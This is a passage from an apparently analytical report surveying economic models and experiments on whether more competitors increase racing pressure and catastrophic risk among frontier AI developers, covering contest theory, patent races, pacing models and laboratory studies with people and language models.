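Adding a player to a group of N lowers the pressure only if π is less than N² − N − 1. Pressure is therefore highest with two players only when π is below 1, that is, when the prize is worth less than the loss from a catastrophe. It is highest with three players when π is between 1 and 5, and with four when π is between 5 and 11.

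Polborn considers a π below 1 a mild assumption. At exactly 1, a player would be indifferent between surviving without the prize and a coin toss between winning and a catastrophe, and almost everyone would refuse that bet if the catastrophe were human extinction. But π is large if a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe, because the player then has little to lose by gambling. On Armstrong and colleagues' scale of enmity, e, π equals e/(1 − e), so π is below 1 only when e is below one half, and a π of 10 corresponds to an e of about 0.9. Extra rivals might therefore reduce racing between American companies that could accept each other's success, but not between governments that each regard the other's victory as a disaster.

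A newcomer's attitude can affect the pressure more than the increase in the number of players does. Suppose two players each have a π of 0.5. Adding a third player with the same π lowers the pressure from 0.10 to 0.095, but adding one with a π of 0.9 raises it to 0.15.

The condition also has the weakness of covering only small steps. In a very decisive contest, a player may gain more from a jump past all its rivals at once, and this gain is larger when there are more rivals to pass. In one of Polborn's examples, risk rises in proportion to looseness, π is 0.1 and decisiveness is 30. The condition then gives a 42% chance of catastrophe with two players and 32% with five. But at the looseness it predicts for five players, a player that loosened by a further 6% would raise its chance of winning from 20% to 59% and add only two percentage points of risk, which is worthwhile even for such a small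 prize. Allowing for such jumps raises the risk with five players to about 38%, so two players remain the worst case, but by a much smaller margin.

All these results concern the safest equilibrium. It is also always an equilibrium for every player to be completely reckless, because one player's caution can't help when the others have none. Polborn assumes that the players settle on the safest equilibrium, which may be harder when more of them have to trust each other.

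### What happened in programming contests

Many contest theorists have recommended limiting entry, some to just two competitors, yet companies that run innovation contests usually let in as many people as they can. In *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) tested the theorists' advice with data from TopCoder, which runs programming competitions.

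TopCoder divided the hundreds of people who entered each event into online rooms of up to 20. Everyone had 75 minutes to solve the same three problems, but they competed mainly against the others in their room, whose names and skill ratings they could see. Room sizes varied, largely because some people who had registered didn't turn up, so Boudreau and colleagues could compare rooms that worked on the same problem with different numbers of competitors, while controlling for skill. Their data covered 645 problems and 9,661 room-problem combinations between 2001 and 2007.

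Each added competitor lowered the average score in a room by 4.6 points, from a mean of 283. The best score fell by only 0.9 points, too little to distinguish from no change. Each added competitor seems to have made everyone try a little less hard but also given the room another chance of an exceptional solution, and the two effects roughly cancelled out in the best score.

The balance depended on the type of problem. About half the problems belonged to a single area, such as geometry, and could usually be solved by a standard method. The others combined several areas, and it was less clear which approach would work.

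| Effect of one more competitor | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in one area | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Problems combining several areas | −2.3 | +2.2 |

Uncertainty weakened the discouraging effect of rivals and made an extra attempt more valuable. The rise in the best score on mixed problems is small enough to be chance, but the difference between the two types of problem is statistically significant. Frontier AI research is probably more like the mixed problems, since nobody knows which methods will produce the next large advance. The best score is also the more relevant measure for a race, because the first developer to finish sets the finish date.

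It is less clear how the strongest competitors react. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* corrects an earlier theory in which every contestant eases off as more enter, and shows that some highly skilled contestants may try harder. In the TopCoder data, scores near the top fell the most, by 9.4 points at the 90th percentile compared with 1.7 at the median. But scores can't go below zero, so weaker programmers' scores had less room to fall.

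This is good evidence that dilution happens among real competitors, though it doesn't transfer easily to AI. Nearly all the rooms had 15 to 20 people, and adding a sixteenth rival may have a very different effect from adding a third. Boudreau and colleagues also had to infer effort from scores. The programmers could only vary how hard they concentrated for 75 minutes, whereas a developer can raise billions of dollars or cut its safety testing.

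### What stays fixed when a lab joins

Polborn's and Gan's models share a formula, though they appear to contradict each other. When Gan gives every lab its own fixed hazard, the part of the pressure that comes from the contest is proportional to Polborn's expression, with Π/B in place of π. Both ratios compare the prize with what a lab would keep if it survived but lost. Gan sets the ratio at 3, so the pressure is highest with three labs, while Polborn keeps it below 1, which puts the peak at two. What a developer would keep after losing the race therefore matters as much as the number of its rivals.

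Gan's main version more strongly supports the view that added rivals increase the pressure to race, because it also reduces each lab's share of the danger whenever another lab joins. Extra speed still gains a lab less in a larger field, but the danger the lab weighs against that gain shrinks faster.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result also needs careful reading, because their firms split a fixed pool of resources among themselves. When a rival enters, a firm can put a larger share of its resources into speed and still move more slowly than before. If two firms with 50 units each put half into speed, a third firm would leave each with 33 units, and each would have to put more than three-quarters into speed to keep its old pace.

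| Model | Resources when a lab joins | Danger from each lab | Prize | Effect on each lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Not modeled; each team draws its capability from the same range | Only the winner's carelessness counts | Fixed | Less careful, unless capabilities are public and the newcomer ranks third or lower |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Fixed for the industry, so less for each firm | Depends on how the firm divides its resources | Goes to the first firm to reach AGI | A larger share of resources goes to speed |
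| Gan, main version | Fixed for each lab | Shrinks, so that the industry's total stays the same at a given research share | Fixed | More research, up to the limit |
| Gan, fixed hazard per lab | Fixed for each lab | Fixed at a given research share | Fixed | Pressure rises up to three labs, then eases |
| Polborn | Not modeled; loosening is free | The least careful player sets it for everyone | Fixed | More careful from the third player on if π is below 1; otherwise less careful at first |

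## The case that only the closest rival matters

In most of the models so far, a new rival is as strong as the existing ones, but real developers are rarely so evenly matched. If only the closest rival matters, a new developer changes the leader's pace only if it narrows the gap between the leader and second place.

One version of this idea is Armstrong and colleagues' result that teams below second place have no effect when capabilities are publicly known. An older version comes from economists who studied patent races in which past work counts.

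### Why a follower that cannot overtake gives up

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole let firms build up experience. Two firms each pay c for a month of research. A firm's chance of making the discovery that month, μ (mu), rises with its experience, ω (omega). If the patent is worth V, a month of research brings an expected profit of

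μ(ω)·V − c

This is negative at first and positive later, so the early months are an investment. The race would be profitable for one firm alone, but two firms would both lose money if they kept going until one succeeded. One firm starts slightly earlier than the other.

The follower quits at once, for a reason that works backward from later in the race:

1. Both firms gain experience at the same speed, so the leader always has more of it.
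2. The leader is therefore the first to reach the point where staying in pays even if its rival never leaves.
3. From then on the leader won't quit. The follower would still lose money by continuing, so it has to leave.
4. The follower can see this coming, so it isn't worth paying for the research that would get it that far.

Even a tiny lead is enough to make the follower quit, because the follower can never become the favorite. It quits even though luck decides who makes the discovery and its chance may be almost as good as the leader's. Economists call this ε-preemption, after the Greek letter they use for very small quantities.

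The argument holds only if the race is too expensive for two firms, because the follower would stay in if both could race to the end and still expect a profit. OpenAI and Anthropic may well be in that position. The argument fits a smaller developer better, if it would have to spend as much as they do without similar sales.

Once the follower has dropped out, the leader can slow down. Fudenberg and co-authors show this with a second model, in which a firm can stand still or advance one or two steps each month. Two steps cost more than twice as much as one. A firm can see what its rival did last month but not what the rival is doing now. The table applies their formulas to an invented example in which the prize is worth 100, one step costs 5, two steps cost 20, and the leader is three steps from the finish.

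| Gap | Leader | Follower | Average steps that month (leader, follower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Takes two steps | Takes two steps | 2, 2 |
| One step | Takes two steps a third of the time, otherwise one | Takes two steps 22% of the time, otherwise quits | 1.3, 0.4 |
| Two steps or more | Takes one step | Quits | 1, 0 |

A follower one step behind can draw level only if the leader happens to go slowly that month. The follower would catch up if the leader always went slowly, but would quit if the leader always went fast, and the leader would then be paying for speed it didn't need. Both firms therefore have to be unpredictable.

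A bigger prize makes only close races more intense. If the prize rises to 140, a leader one step ahead goes fast 60% of the time instead of 33%, but a leader two steps ahead still takes one step a month. So a leader that nobody could catch would not hurry, even for a very valuable prize.

In this model, the follower stays in the race because it can make progress for a month before the leader notices. As that delay shrinks, any lead becomes enough to end the race. Research in stages can also keep a follower in the race. If a firm must make a preliminary invention before it can develop the final product, a follower may get lucky and make that invention before the leader, which can put it so far ahead that the old leader quits. Depending on the costs and the odds, a follower may leave immediately, stay for a limited time or stay until somebody wins.

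AI development has both features. Developers keep their strongest models private for a time, and a lab that is behind can find a better training method first. The top of the benchmarks changes often, which suggests that overtaking is common, at least among developers that are already close. So the model predicts that Anthropic and OpenAI will race hard. The model has only two firms, but the same reasoning suggests that a third firm with no hope of overtaking would quit too, without changing the leader's pace.

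### How effort changes with the gap

Harris and Vickers (1985) reached a similar conclusion in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, which studies two players racing to a finish line. In their model, the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. If competition affects the winner, it does so only in the first stage of the race.

Followers don't drop out so completely when progress is uncertain. In the main model of Harris and Vickers's *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the leader makes more effort than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro's *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987) found the same pattern in a two-stage patent race: the leader does more research than the follower, and both do more if the follower catches up. A weak entrant would then have little effect on the leader until it came close.

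In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) tested this pattern in a laboratory with 94 people, who played 470 races in pairs. The races used a version of the 1983 step-by-step model. In each round a player could invest nothing, one point or two points, at a cost of 0, 0.2 or 0.8. The first to reach 16 points won a prize of 20. If both players invested, each gained an extra point, which represented what companies learn from each other's research. Some races began level, and in others one player started two or four points ahead.

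| Player's position at the start of a round | Average investment, long races | Average investment, short races |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Ahead | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Behind | 0.84 | 0.96 |

The order matches the theory, but the differences are smaller than predicted. In theory, a player who is two or more points behind invests nothing, and the player in front then invests only one point a round. The averages include rounds with a one-point gap, where the theory allows more effort. Even allowing for those rounds, followers invested far more than they would have if they had given up, though about 95% of the players who started ahead won. Perhaps they disliked quitting a game. Kassab and Xie note that a 2002 experiment by Zizzo gave the theory less support. Leaders there did not invest more than followers, and investment did not change with the gap as predicted.

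These experiments support the claim that competitors try harder when a race is close. They give less support to the claim that a leader can relax once its rival is clearly behind, because real followers may keep going when a calculating follower would quit.

### When a leader can afford to wait

A leader in AI may also want to slow down because it fears what it is building. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier," or slowing capability research so that safety work could catch up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two profit-seeking firms would do this without a government forcing them to.

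Each firm chooses a speed from 0, which means pausing, to 1, which means racing. Its capability, A, is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed, g, which is between 0 and 1. One can think of the threshold as the most capable AI that current safety research can handle. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the risk may grow with the distance. A disaster would end both firms' profits. Until then, firm i earns

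exp(α·Aᵢ − β·Aⱼ)

where α (alpha) measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profit and β (beta) how much its rival's progress lowers it. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

Only the more capable firm's position creates danger, so a follower can race to catch up without adding to it. This allows what Fudenberg and Koh call the pacing profile, in which the follower always races, while the leader may race for a while and then pauses until either the follower or the safety threshold catches up. If the two firms are level and not too far above the threshold, they both wait for safety to catch up and then advance with it at speed g. But if safety is far behind, the leader may race forever, because it would give up too much growth and face too much danger while it waited.

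Whether the firms can keep this up depends on the hazard, or how likely a disaster is per unit of time above the threshold. The simplest case is a constant hazard:

- **Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race.** Racing together makes their profits grow faster than pacing would, by more than enough to make up for the danger. Two level firms can't pace forever because either would gain by racing, whatever its rival did.
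- **Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they might race or pace.** Both would be better off pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race no matter what will race too.
- **Above (1 − g)α, constant racing breaks down.** A leader at the threshold gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because the safety is worth more than the lost profit.

The middle range is (1 − g)β wide, so it grows with β, the harm a rival's progress does to a firm's profits. If α is 2, β is 1 and g, the rate of safety progress, is 0.5, the two boundaries are at 0.5 and 1. If g is 0.9 instead, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes pacing easier, mainly because a firm gives up less growth by staying within the threshold.

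In one example from the middle range, the leader is at the threshold and slightly ahead. If it slows down until the follower catches up, and the follower then keeps racing, the leader ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced all along. If the follower will slow down once the firms are level, the leader does better by letting it catch up. So the leader's choice depends on both how close its nearest rival is and what it expects that rival to do next. In the patent-race models, firms race hardest when they are level, but here both can slow down at that point.

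Pacing is harder if firms can hide their progress. Suppose a model becomes visible, earns money and creates danger only some time after a firm develops it. A firm that breaks the pace can then build a lead of (1 − g) times that delay before its rival notices. The length of the delay doesn't change whether firms can pace together in the low range, where they can't, or in the high range, where they can. In between, if the hazard never rises above the upper boundary, pacing can last only when the delay is short enough. With α at 2, β at 1, g at one half and a discount rate of 3, raising a constant hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the longest workable delay about seven times as long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR, which tests frontier models, could shorten the delay by reporting on models before their release.

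Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), shows that more openness does not always help. In its model, a firm that stops cannot restart, and the danger comes from developing AI rather than using it. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point where neither would gain from continuing alone. But a firm may also worry that its rival is irrational and will never stop. With a moderate amount of trust, faster detection can then make matters worse for a time, because a firm loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first.

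Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument for a stopping point also works with more than two firms, because each firm that stops knows the others will see it and follow. Restraint can therefore still be possible in a crowded field. Pacing is more demanding, because a leader that waits needs some assurance about every developer that could pass it. If Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down together, the next developer would become the rival that matters, and their lead over it would limit how long they could wait.

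### What developers know about the gap

A company can respond to its closest rival only if it knows roughly how close that rival is. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) find that when states racing to build a dangerous technology learn about each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but have more reason to cut corners if they are close.

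The model adds luck to Armstrong and colleagues' race. If one side leads by d in performance, meaning capability minus safety,

chance that it wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−m·d))

where m measures decisiveness. If m is infinite, the better performer always wins, as in the original model. Emery-Xu and co-authors find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues found that publishing everyone's capabilities could make a race more dangerous than letting each team know only its own. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an early draft of the same work, shows that this holds only when the race is decisive. In one example, where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous only when m, which measures decisiveness, is above about 6. At that level, a team with a performance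 lead of 0.1 has a 65% chance of winning.

Players who know they are far apart become much more careful as luck grows more important, because cutting corners would do little to change who wins. Players that can't see each other's positions never learn that one of them has almost no chance of winning, so they stay worried. A distant rival can therefore put pressure on a leader that doesn't know the rival is far behind. That could easily happen in AI, where developers can't test each other's unreleased models.

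### Experiments with safe and unsafe development

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people react to being ahead or behind. Participants played in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round they chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and also earned more. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won 100 points, but unsafe choices raised the winner's risk of a setback that would erase all its earnings. A winner that had always chosen unsafe development faced a risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

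Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered hypotheses failed. People did not choose unsafe development noticeably less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The strongest predictor of a player's choice was the opponent's previous move. For players who were level with their opponent and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 84%.

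The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen safely, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves (p = 0.113). The estimated effect also changed direction for players who had just made an unsafe choice. These analyses were exploratory, so they are better for generating hypotheses than for testing them.

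If followers do take more risks, that would seem to contradict the theory that they give up, but followers in this game had nothing to gain by giving up. Unsafe development cost nothing up front and paid more in every round, and only a winner could suffer the setback. A company that is behind in AI has to pay for chips to keep competing, so it may quit where these players would have gambled. If speed comes mainly from skipping safety work, the experiment is a better guide to what that company would do.

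The experiment always had two players, so it can't separate the effect of the gap from the effect of the number of rivals. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put language models in the same game and added races with three to five companies. In the two-company races, the opponent's last move best predicted what Claude Sonnet 5 did, as it did for people, while GPT-5-nano's choices depended most on how far ahead or behind it was.

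They ran 180 of the larger races with two OpenAI models, which made 6,120 decisions:

| Share of unsafe choices | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| Four companies | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| Five companies | 21.9% | 84.0% |
| When leading or tied for the lead | 19.7% | 83.6% |
| When in the middle | 30.4% | 84.8% |
| When last | 33.1% | 86.5% |

Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of companies. Pham and colleagues do not attribute the differences between races of three, four and five companies to group size, because the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed. For example, if every company played safe, each earned 0.33 points a round in a race of three but lost 0.2 in a race of five. GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, but position made little difference to GPT-5.4-nano's choices.

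Even the link with position changed with the instructions. When they described GPT-5-nano's company as run by someone fond of risk, the player in the lead became the most reckless, possibly because unsafe players move faster and so tend to end up in front. Such instructions also changed behavior far more than position did. Across the models that Pham and colleagues tested this way, going from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. These results are therefore weak evidence of how companies behave.

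### Disk drives and drugs

Evidence from real industries is mixed. A 1997 study by the economist Josh Lerner covered disk-drive makers from 1971 to 1988, when the technology was improving quickly and products were easy to compare. Lerner found that firms trailing the technological leader were the most likely to improve their drives. This fits the idea that distance from the leader matters, but it contradicts the prediction that followers try less hard than leaders.

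Part of the explanation may be that Lerner observed progress rather than effort. A company that is behind can improve by copying the leader, so it may advance faster while spending less. Also, a disk-drive maker that lost in one generation of drives could still compete in the next.

In their 1994 study of drug discovery, Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson used internal records from ten large pharmaceutical companies, broken down by research program, to see whether a company invested more when its rivals did. Once they allowed for scientific advances that gave every company a reason to invest, they found only a weak connection. The companies seemed to respond more to scientific opportunities and their own strengths than to each other.

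This finding is evidence against all three views of racing, since rivals hardly seemed to matter, whether there were many or few. It probably applies less to frontier AI. Several drugs for the same disease can make money, and drug companies learn from each other's results, whereas AI developers release directly comparable models every few weeks. Still, the study suggests that companies investing in the same thing at the same time aren't necessarily racing, and may all have noticed the same opportunity.

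### Whether a crowd of weak followers can be ignored

The main objection is that any follower could overtake the leader, not just the developer in second place. Suppose each distant follower has a 3% chance a year of finding a method that takes it past the leader. The leader can probably ignore one such follower, but with ten, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is about 26%, if their chances are independent. In Lee and Wilde's model, a firm responds to the combined rate at which its rivals are expected to innovate, so ten weak rivals can create as much pressure as one strong one.

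The gap between first and second place also tends to be smaller in a larger field, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If developers' capabilities are drawn at random from the same range, the average gap between the top two is a third of that range with two developers and a sixth with five. So someone deciding how many AI companies to allow should care about the number, even if each company later watches only its closest rival.

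Distant followers may not try very hard to overtake the leader. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe modeled this choice for states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). In their model, when the competitors are only moderately hostile or the follower is not very capable, the follower does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A weak follower would then become a serious threat only after closing the gap, when it would already be the closest rival.

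Followers' chances of a breakthrough are also unlikely to be independent. AI researchers read the same papers and often change employers, so when one lab could find a method, others are often about to find it too. If a breakthrough also needs a great deal of computing power, the leader is more likely than a follower to make it first or use it best. Ten followers may therefore add much less than ten independent chances would.

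A leader that can see a follower coming and still has time to respond may not need to speed up until the gap starts to close. This argument is convincing for followers that depend on large data centers, which are hard to hide and slow to build. It is much less convincing for a follower that could improve its algorithms in secret, because the leader might not learn of the advance until the new model came out.

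Weak followers can affect the danger even if they don't affect the leader's pace. In the draft by Emery and colleagues, the losing side's carelessness can also cause a disaster, and for plausible settings the risk rises as that carelessness is given more weight. Losers tend to be the less capable players, which cut more corners on safety, and each side has less reason to be careful when safety also depends on the other.

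## Whether a weaker entrant lowers the leader's chance of winning

If no competitor changes its effort, any new rival lowers the leader's chance of winning. In the patent-race example, an entrant with an arrival rate of 1% a month cuts that chance from 67% to 60%.

The drop in the leader's chance of winning can look larger when the labs differ in how far behind they are. Gan's model turns arrival dates into chances of winning the commercial prize, and it gives a lab one year ahead of two level rivals a 55% chance. If the follower is instead three months behind the leader and the entrant nine months behind, the leader's chance with Gan's inputs is 56% without the entrant and 43% with it. The entrant matters that much only because Gan assumes that a head start isn't very decisive. If κ, which measures how decisive a head start is, were four times as large, the entrant would lower the leader's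 chance only from 71% to 68%.

In practice, the leader and the follower would both react to the newcomer, and their reactions could reduce the loss, increase it, or turn it into a gain.

### What happens when everyone adjusts

A Tullock contest can include these reactions if the contestants differ in strength. A contestant's strength, v, is what the prize is worth to it, measured in units of effort. A developer with a strength of 3 might value the prize three times as much as one with a strength of 1, or get three times as much research out of each dollar. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) point out in *The all-pay auction with complete information* that these two cases are mathematically equivalent.

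Let decisiveness be 1, and write X for everyone's effort added together. Contestant i puts in xᵢ and expects to gain

vᵢ·xᵢ/X − xᵢ

It stops adding effort when one more unit is worth exactly what it costs:

vᵢ·(X − xᵢ)/X² = 1

Since xᵢ/X is the contestant's chance of winning, this rearranges to

chance that contestant i wins = 1 − X/vᵢ

The chances of all n active contestants have to add up to 1, so

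X = (n − 1) / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂ + … + 1/vₙ)

Stein (2002), in *Asymmetric Rent-Seeking with More Than Two Contestants*, solved this contest for any number of unequal contestants. A contestant takes part only if its strength is greater than the total effort it would face if it entered. Thach, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests*, express this as a procedure that admits contestants in order of strength, strongest first, until it reaches one too weak to gain from entering.

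In a contest between a leader with a strength of 3 and a follower with a strength of 1, the leader wins 75% of the time and total effort is 0.75. The table shows these figures with entrants of different strengths added.

| Entrant's strength | Leader's chance | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Entrant's effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 or less | 75% | 0.563 | 0.188 | 0 |
| 1 | 71.4% | 0.612 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
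| 1.5 | 66.7% | 0.667 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.750 | 0 | 0.750 |
| 6 | 33.3% | 0.667 | 0 | 1.333 |

An entrant with a strength below 0.75 stays out of the race, so the leader's chance of winning doesn't change. An entrant as strong as the follower lowers that chance by 3.6 percentage points. The drop would have been 10.5 points if the leader and follower had kept their old efforts, so their changes in effort offset about two-thirds of it. An entrant with a strength of 1.5 drives the follower out of the race and takes its place.

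Adding more weak rivals lowers the leader's chance of winning only slightly further. With three rivals of strength 1, the leader wins 70% of the time, and with ten it wins 67.7%. Its chance never falls below two-thirds, because rivals of that strength stop adding effort as total effort approaches 1. This partly answers the worry about a crowd of weak followers, but only if they stay weak. The model does not include the possibility that a follower happens to discover a method that makes it strong.

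In this model, an entrant that joins by choice always lowers the leader's chance of winning. It joins only if its strength is greater than the existing total effort, X, and its entry then raises X. A higher X lowers 1 − X/v, the chance of winning, for everyone who was already there. *Rent-seeking with asymmetric valuations* (Matros, 2006) also finds that adding a player lowers every existing player's chance of winning, while each one's spending may go up or down. The strongest contestant loses the fewest percentage points because the same rise in X is a smaller share of its v. In the example, the leader loses 3.6 points and the follower loses 10.7.

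### Why the leader speeds up while the follower slows down

The entrant of strength 1 raises the leader's effort by 9% and cuts the follower's by 35%. As in symmetric contests, 1% more effort raises a contestant's chance of winning by p(1 − p) percentage points, where p is its current chance. This gain is largest when p is one half. The entrant lowers the leader's chance from 75% toward one half, so the leader gains more from extra effort, but it lowers the follower's chance from 25% to 14%, so the follower gains less.

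A contestant's effort is X(1 − X/v), which rises with X only while X is less than half of v, or equivalently, while the contestant has a better than even chance of winning. In the table, the leader's effort peaks when the entrant is as strong as the leader, then falls as the entrant becomes the favorite.

So people who think rivals add pressure and people who think they dilute the reward can both be right about the same race, if the first group is thinking of the leader and the second of the followers. But AI may not have a favorite at present. The developer at the top of Epoch AI's index changes so often that it is hard to argue that any developer has more than an even chance of lasting leadership. If none does, a new entrant makes every existing developer reduce its effort.

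In this model, a new entrant can make the leader speed up only if the leader has greater strength, meaning a lasting advantage such as more money or better researchers. A three-month lead is a head start, meaning work already done. Suppose two developers both have a strength of 1 and one has a head start worth 0.1 units of effort. Without the head start, each would put in 0.25 units. With it, the leader puts in 0.15, and its chance of winning stays at one half. If a third developer of strength 1 joins, the leader cuts its new effort to 0.12. A contestant without a head start would also cut its effort. Anthropic and OpenAI have both kinds of advantage over a company like Z.ai, but either may have only a head start over the other, which a good training run can erase.

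### When an entrant pushes out a stronger rival

An entrant helps the leader only if it drives away a rival more dangerous than itself. It can't do this in the contest above, because any contestant can stay in with very little effort. But a rival may leave if staying in the race has a fixed cost, such as paying for a minimum research staff and enough computing power to train a competitive model.

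A contestant's expected profit before any fixed cost is v·p². In the example, the follower expects 1 × 0.25², or 0.0625. If staying in costs each contestant 0.055, the follower expects a net profit of 0.0075 and stays. Now an entrant with a strength of 0.8 joins and is committed to staying, perhaps because a government funds it.

| Who is competing | Leader's chance | Leader's effort | Total effort |
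|---|---|---|---|
| Leader and follower | 75.0% | 0.563 | 0.750 |
| Leader, follower and entrant | 74.2% | 0.574 | 0.774 |
| Leader and entrant, after the follower quits | 78.9% | 0.499 | 0.632 |

When all three compete, the follower's expected profit falls to 0.051, which no longer covers the fixed cost, so it quits. The leader then faces a weaker rival than before, wins more often and puts in less effort. Total effort falls by 16%, which also makes the race longer if effort stands for arrival rates.

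The leader's lower effort fits the theory of two-player contests. Nti (1999), in *Rent-seeking with asymmetric valuations*, finds that a stronger underdog makes both players try harder, so replacing an underdog with a weaker one should make both try less.

This example shows that a weak entrant can help a leader, but only if several conditions hold. The fixed cost must be between 0.051 and 0.0625. If it is lower, the follower stays, and if it is higher, the follower would have left before the entrant arrived. At a cost of 0.055, the entrant's strength must be between about 0.78 and 1, because a weaker one doesn't drive the follower out and a stronger one is a tougher opponent than the follower was. The entrant also loses money. To break even after the follower left, it would need a strength of at least 0.95, and replacing the follower with such a company would improve the leader's chance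 of winning by less than one percentage point.

The follower must also be able to save the fixed cost by leaving. A developer that has already bought its chips can't get all of that money back, so it might carry on even if it regrets starting. The effect is more likely when a developer is deciding whether to pay for its next generation of data centers. A heavily subsidized Chinese developer could lead a private company in third or fourth place to decide that the next round of spending isn't worthwhile. It is much less likely to drive out the second-place developer, whose exit would help the leader most.

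### When later challengers deter the first

A leader can also benefit from rivals that never enter. *Odd, Enter; Even, Out* (Rasmusen, 2017) models a leader who holds a position worth V and faces a series of possible challengers. Each challenger must pay a cost, c, to fight for the position. Everyone in a fight has an equal chance of winning, and the losers disappear for good. Whoever leads when no one else will challenge receives V.

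Rasmusen's example has V at 100 and c at 40, and the outcome depends on how many possible challengers there are:

- **One challenger.** It enters and fights. It wins half the time, so it expects 50 − 40 = 10.
- **Two challengers.** Whichever enters first has to beat the leader and then the other challenger. It wins both fights only a quarter of the time, so it expects 25 − 40 = −15. If both enter and all three fight at once, each challenger expects about −7. Neither enters.
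- **Three challengers.** The first can enter safely, because once its fight is over, two challengers remain, and two challengers deter each other.
- **Four challengers.** After a first fight three would remain, one of which would enter, so nobody wants to go first.

The pattern continues, with one challenger entering when the number of possible challengers is odd and none when it is even. A second possible challenger therefore raises the leader's chance of keeping its position from 50% to 100%, and a third lowers it to 50% again. The leader can be safe even when it is weaker than every challenger.

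The strict alternation holds only when the prize is worth between two and three times the cost of entry. If it is worth between three and four times the cost, two potential challengers would both enter, but three would all stay out. When many companies might enter and none knows the exact number, each should put the chance that the number is even at close to one half. Rasmusen's formulas then imply that nobody enters if the prize is worth 2.5 times the cost of entry, but a challenger does if it is worth more than about 2.7 times the cost.

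Not much of this carries over directly to AI, where a developer that loses the lead doesn't disappear and often wins it back within months. In the model, fighting also costs nothing once a challenger has paid to enter. But in AI too, overtaking a leader is worth less when somebody else is likely to overtake you soon afterward. A company considering spending tens of billions of dollars to pass Anthropic would have to ask how long it could expect to stay ahead.

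### Races that the greatest effort always wins

Suppose luck plays no part and whoever puts in the most effort always wins. Economists call this an all-pay auction, because it works like an auction in which the losers also pay their bids. It is the limit of the Tullock contest as decisiveness becomes very large.

According to Baye and colleagues, contestants in this case choose their effort at random, because a rival could beat a predictable effort by putting in very slightly more. With strengths of 3 and 1, the leader picks its effort at random between 0 and 1. The follower puts in nothing two-thirds of the time and otherwise picks at random from the same range. The leader wins 83% of the time, with an average effort of 0.5 against the follower's 0.17.

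An entrant with a strength of 0.8 would stay out. An effort of x beats the leader with probability x, and the entrant must also beat the follower, so its expected gain is at most 0.8x, which is less than the effort it puts in. The same is true of any number of entrants weaker than the follower, so in this kind of race the third-ranked developer and everyone below it have no effect, which is the strongest form of the view that only the closest rival matters.

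The exception is an entrant exactly as strong as the follower, in which case many outcomes are possible. The entrant may stay out, which changes nothing. If the follower and the entrant instead behave identically, the leader's chance of winning in this example falls slightly, to 82%, and its average effort also falls a little, to 0.47. In a Tullock contest, the same entrant makes the leader increase its effort.

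Baye, Kovenock and de Vries showed in 1993 that a very strong contestant can lower the total effort in a contest, so an organizer who wants as much effort as possible may do better by excluding the strongest contestant. Economists usually apply this exclusion principle to politicians and lobbyists. According to *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, it may explain why politicians narrow the field of competitors for a political prize.

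Excluding the strongest contestant can raise total effort because weaker contestants give up when one is far ahead, which lets the strong one win with little effort. With strengths of 3, 1 and 0.9, total effort averages 0.67. Without the strongest contestant, the other two are nearly even, and total effort rises to 0.86. A dominant newcomer could therefore reduce effort in a close race. If the contestant with a strength of 3 joined the other two, the one with a strength of 1 would cut its average effort from 0.45 to 0.17.

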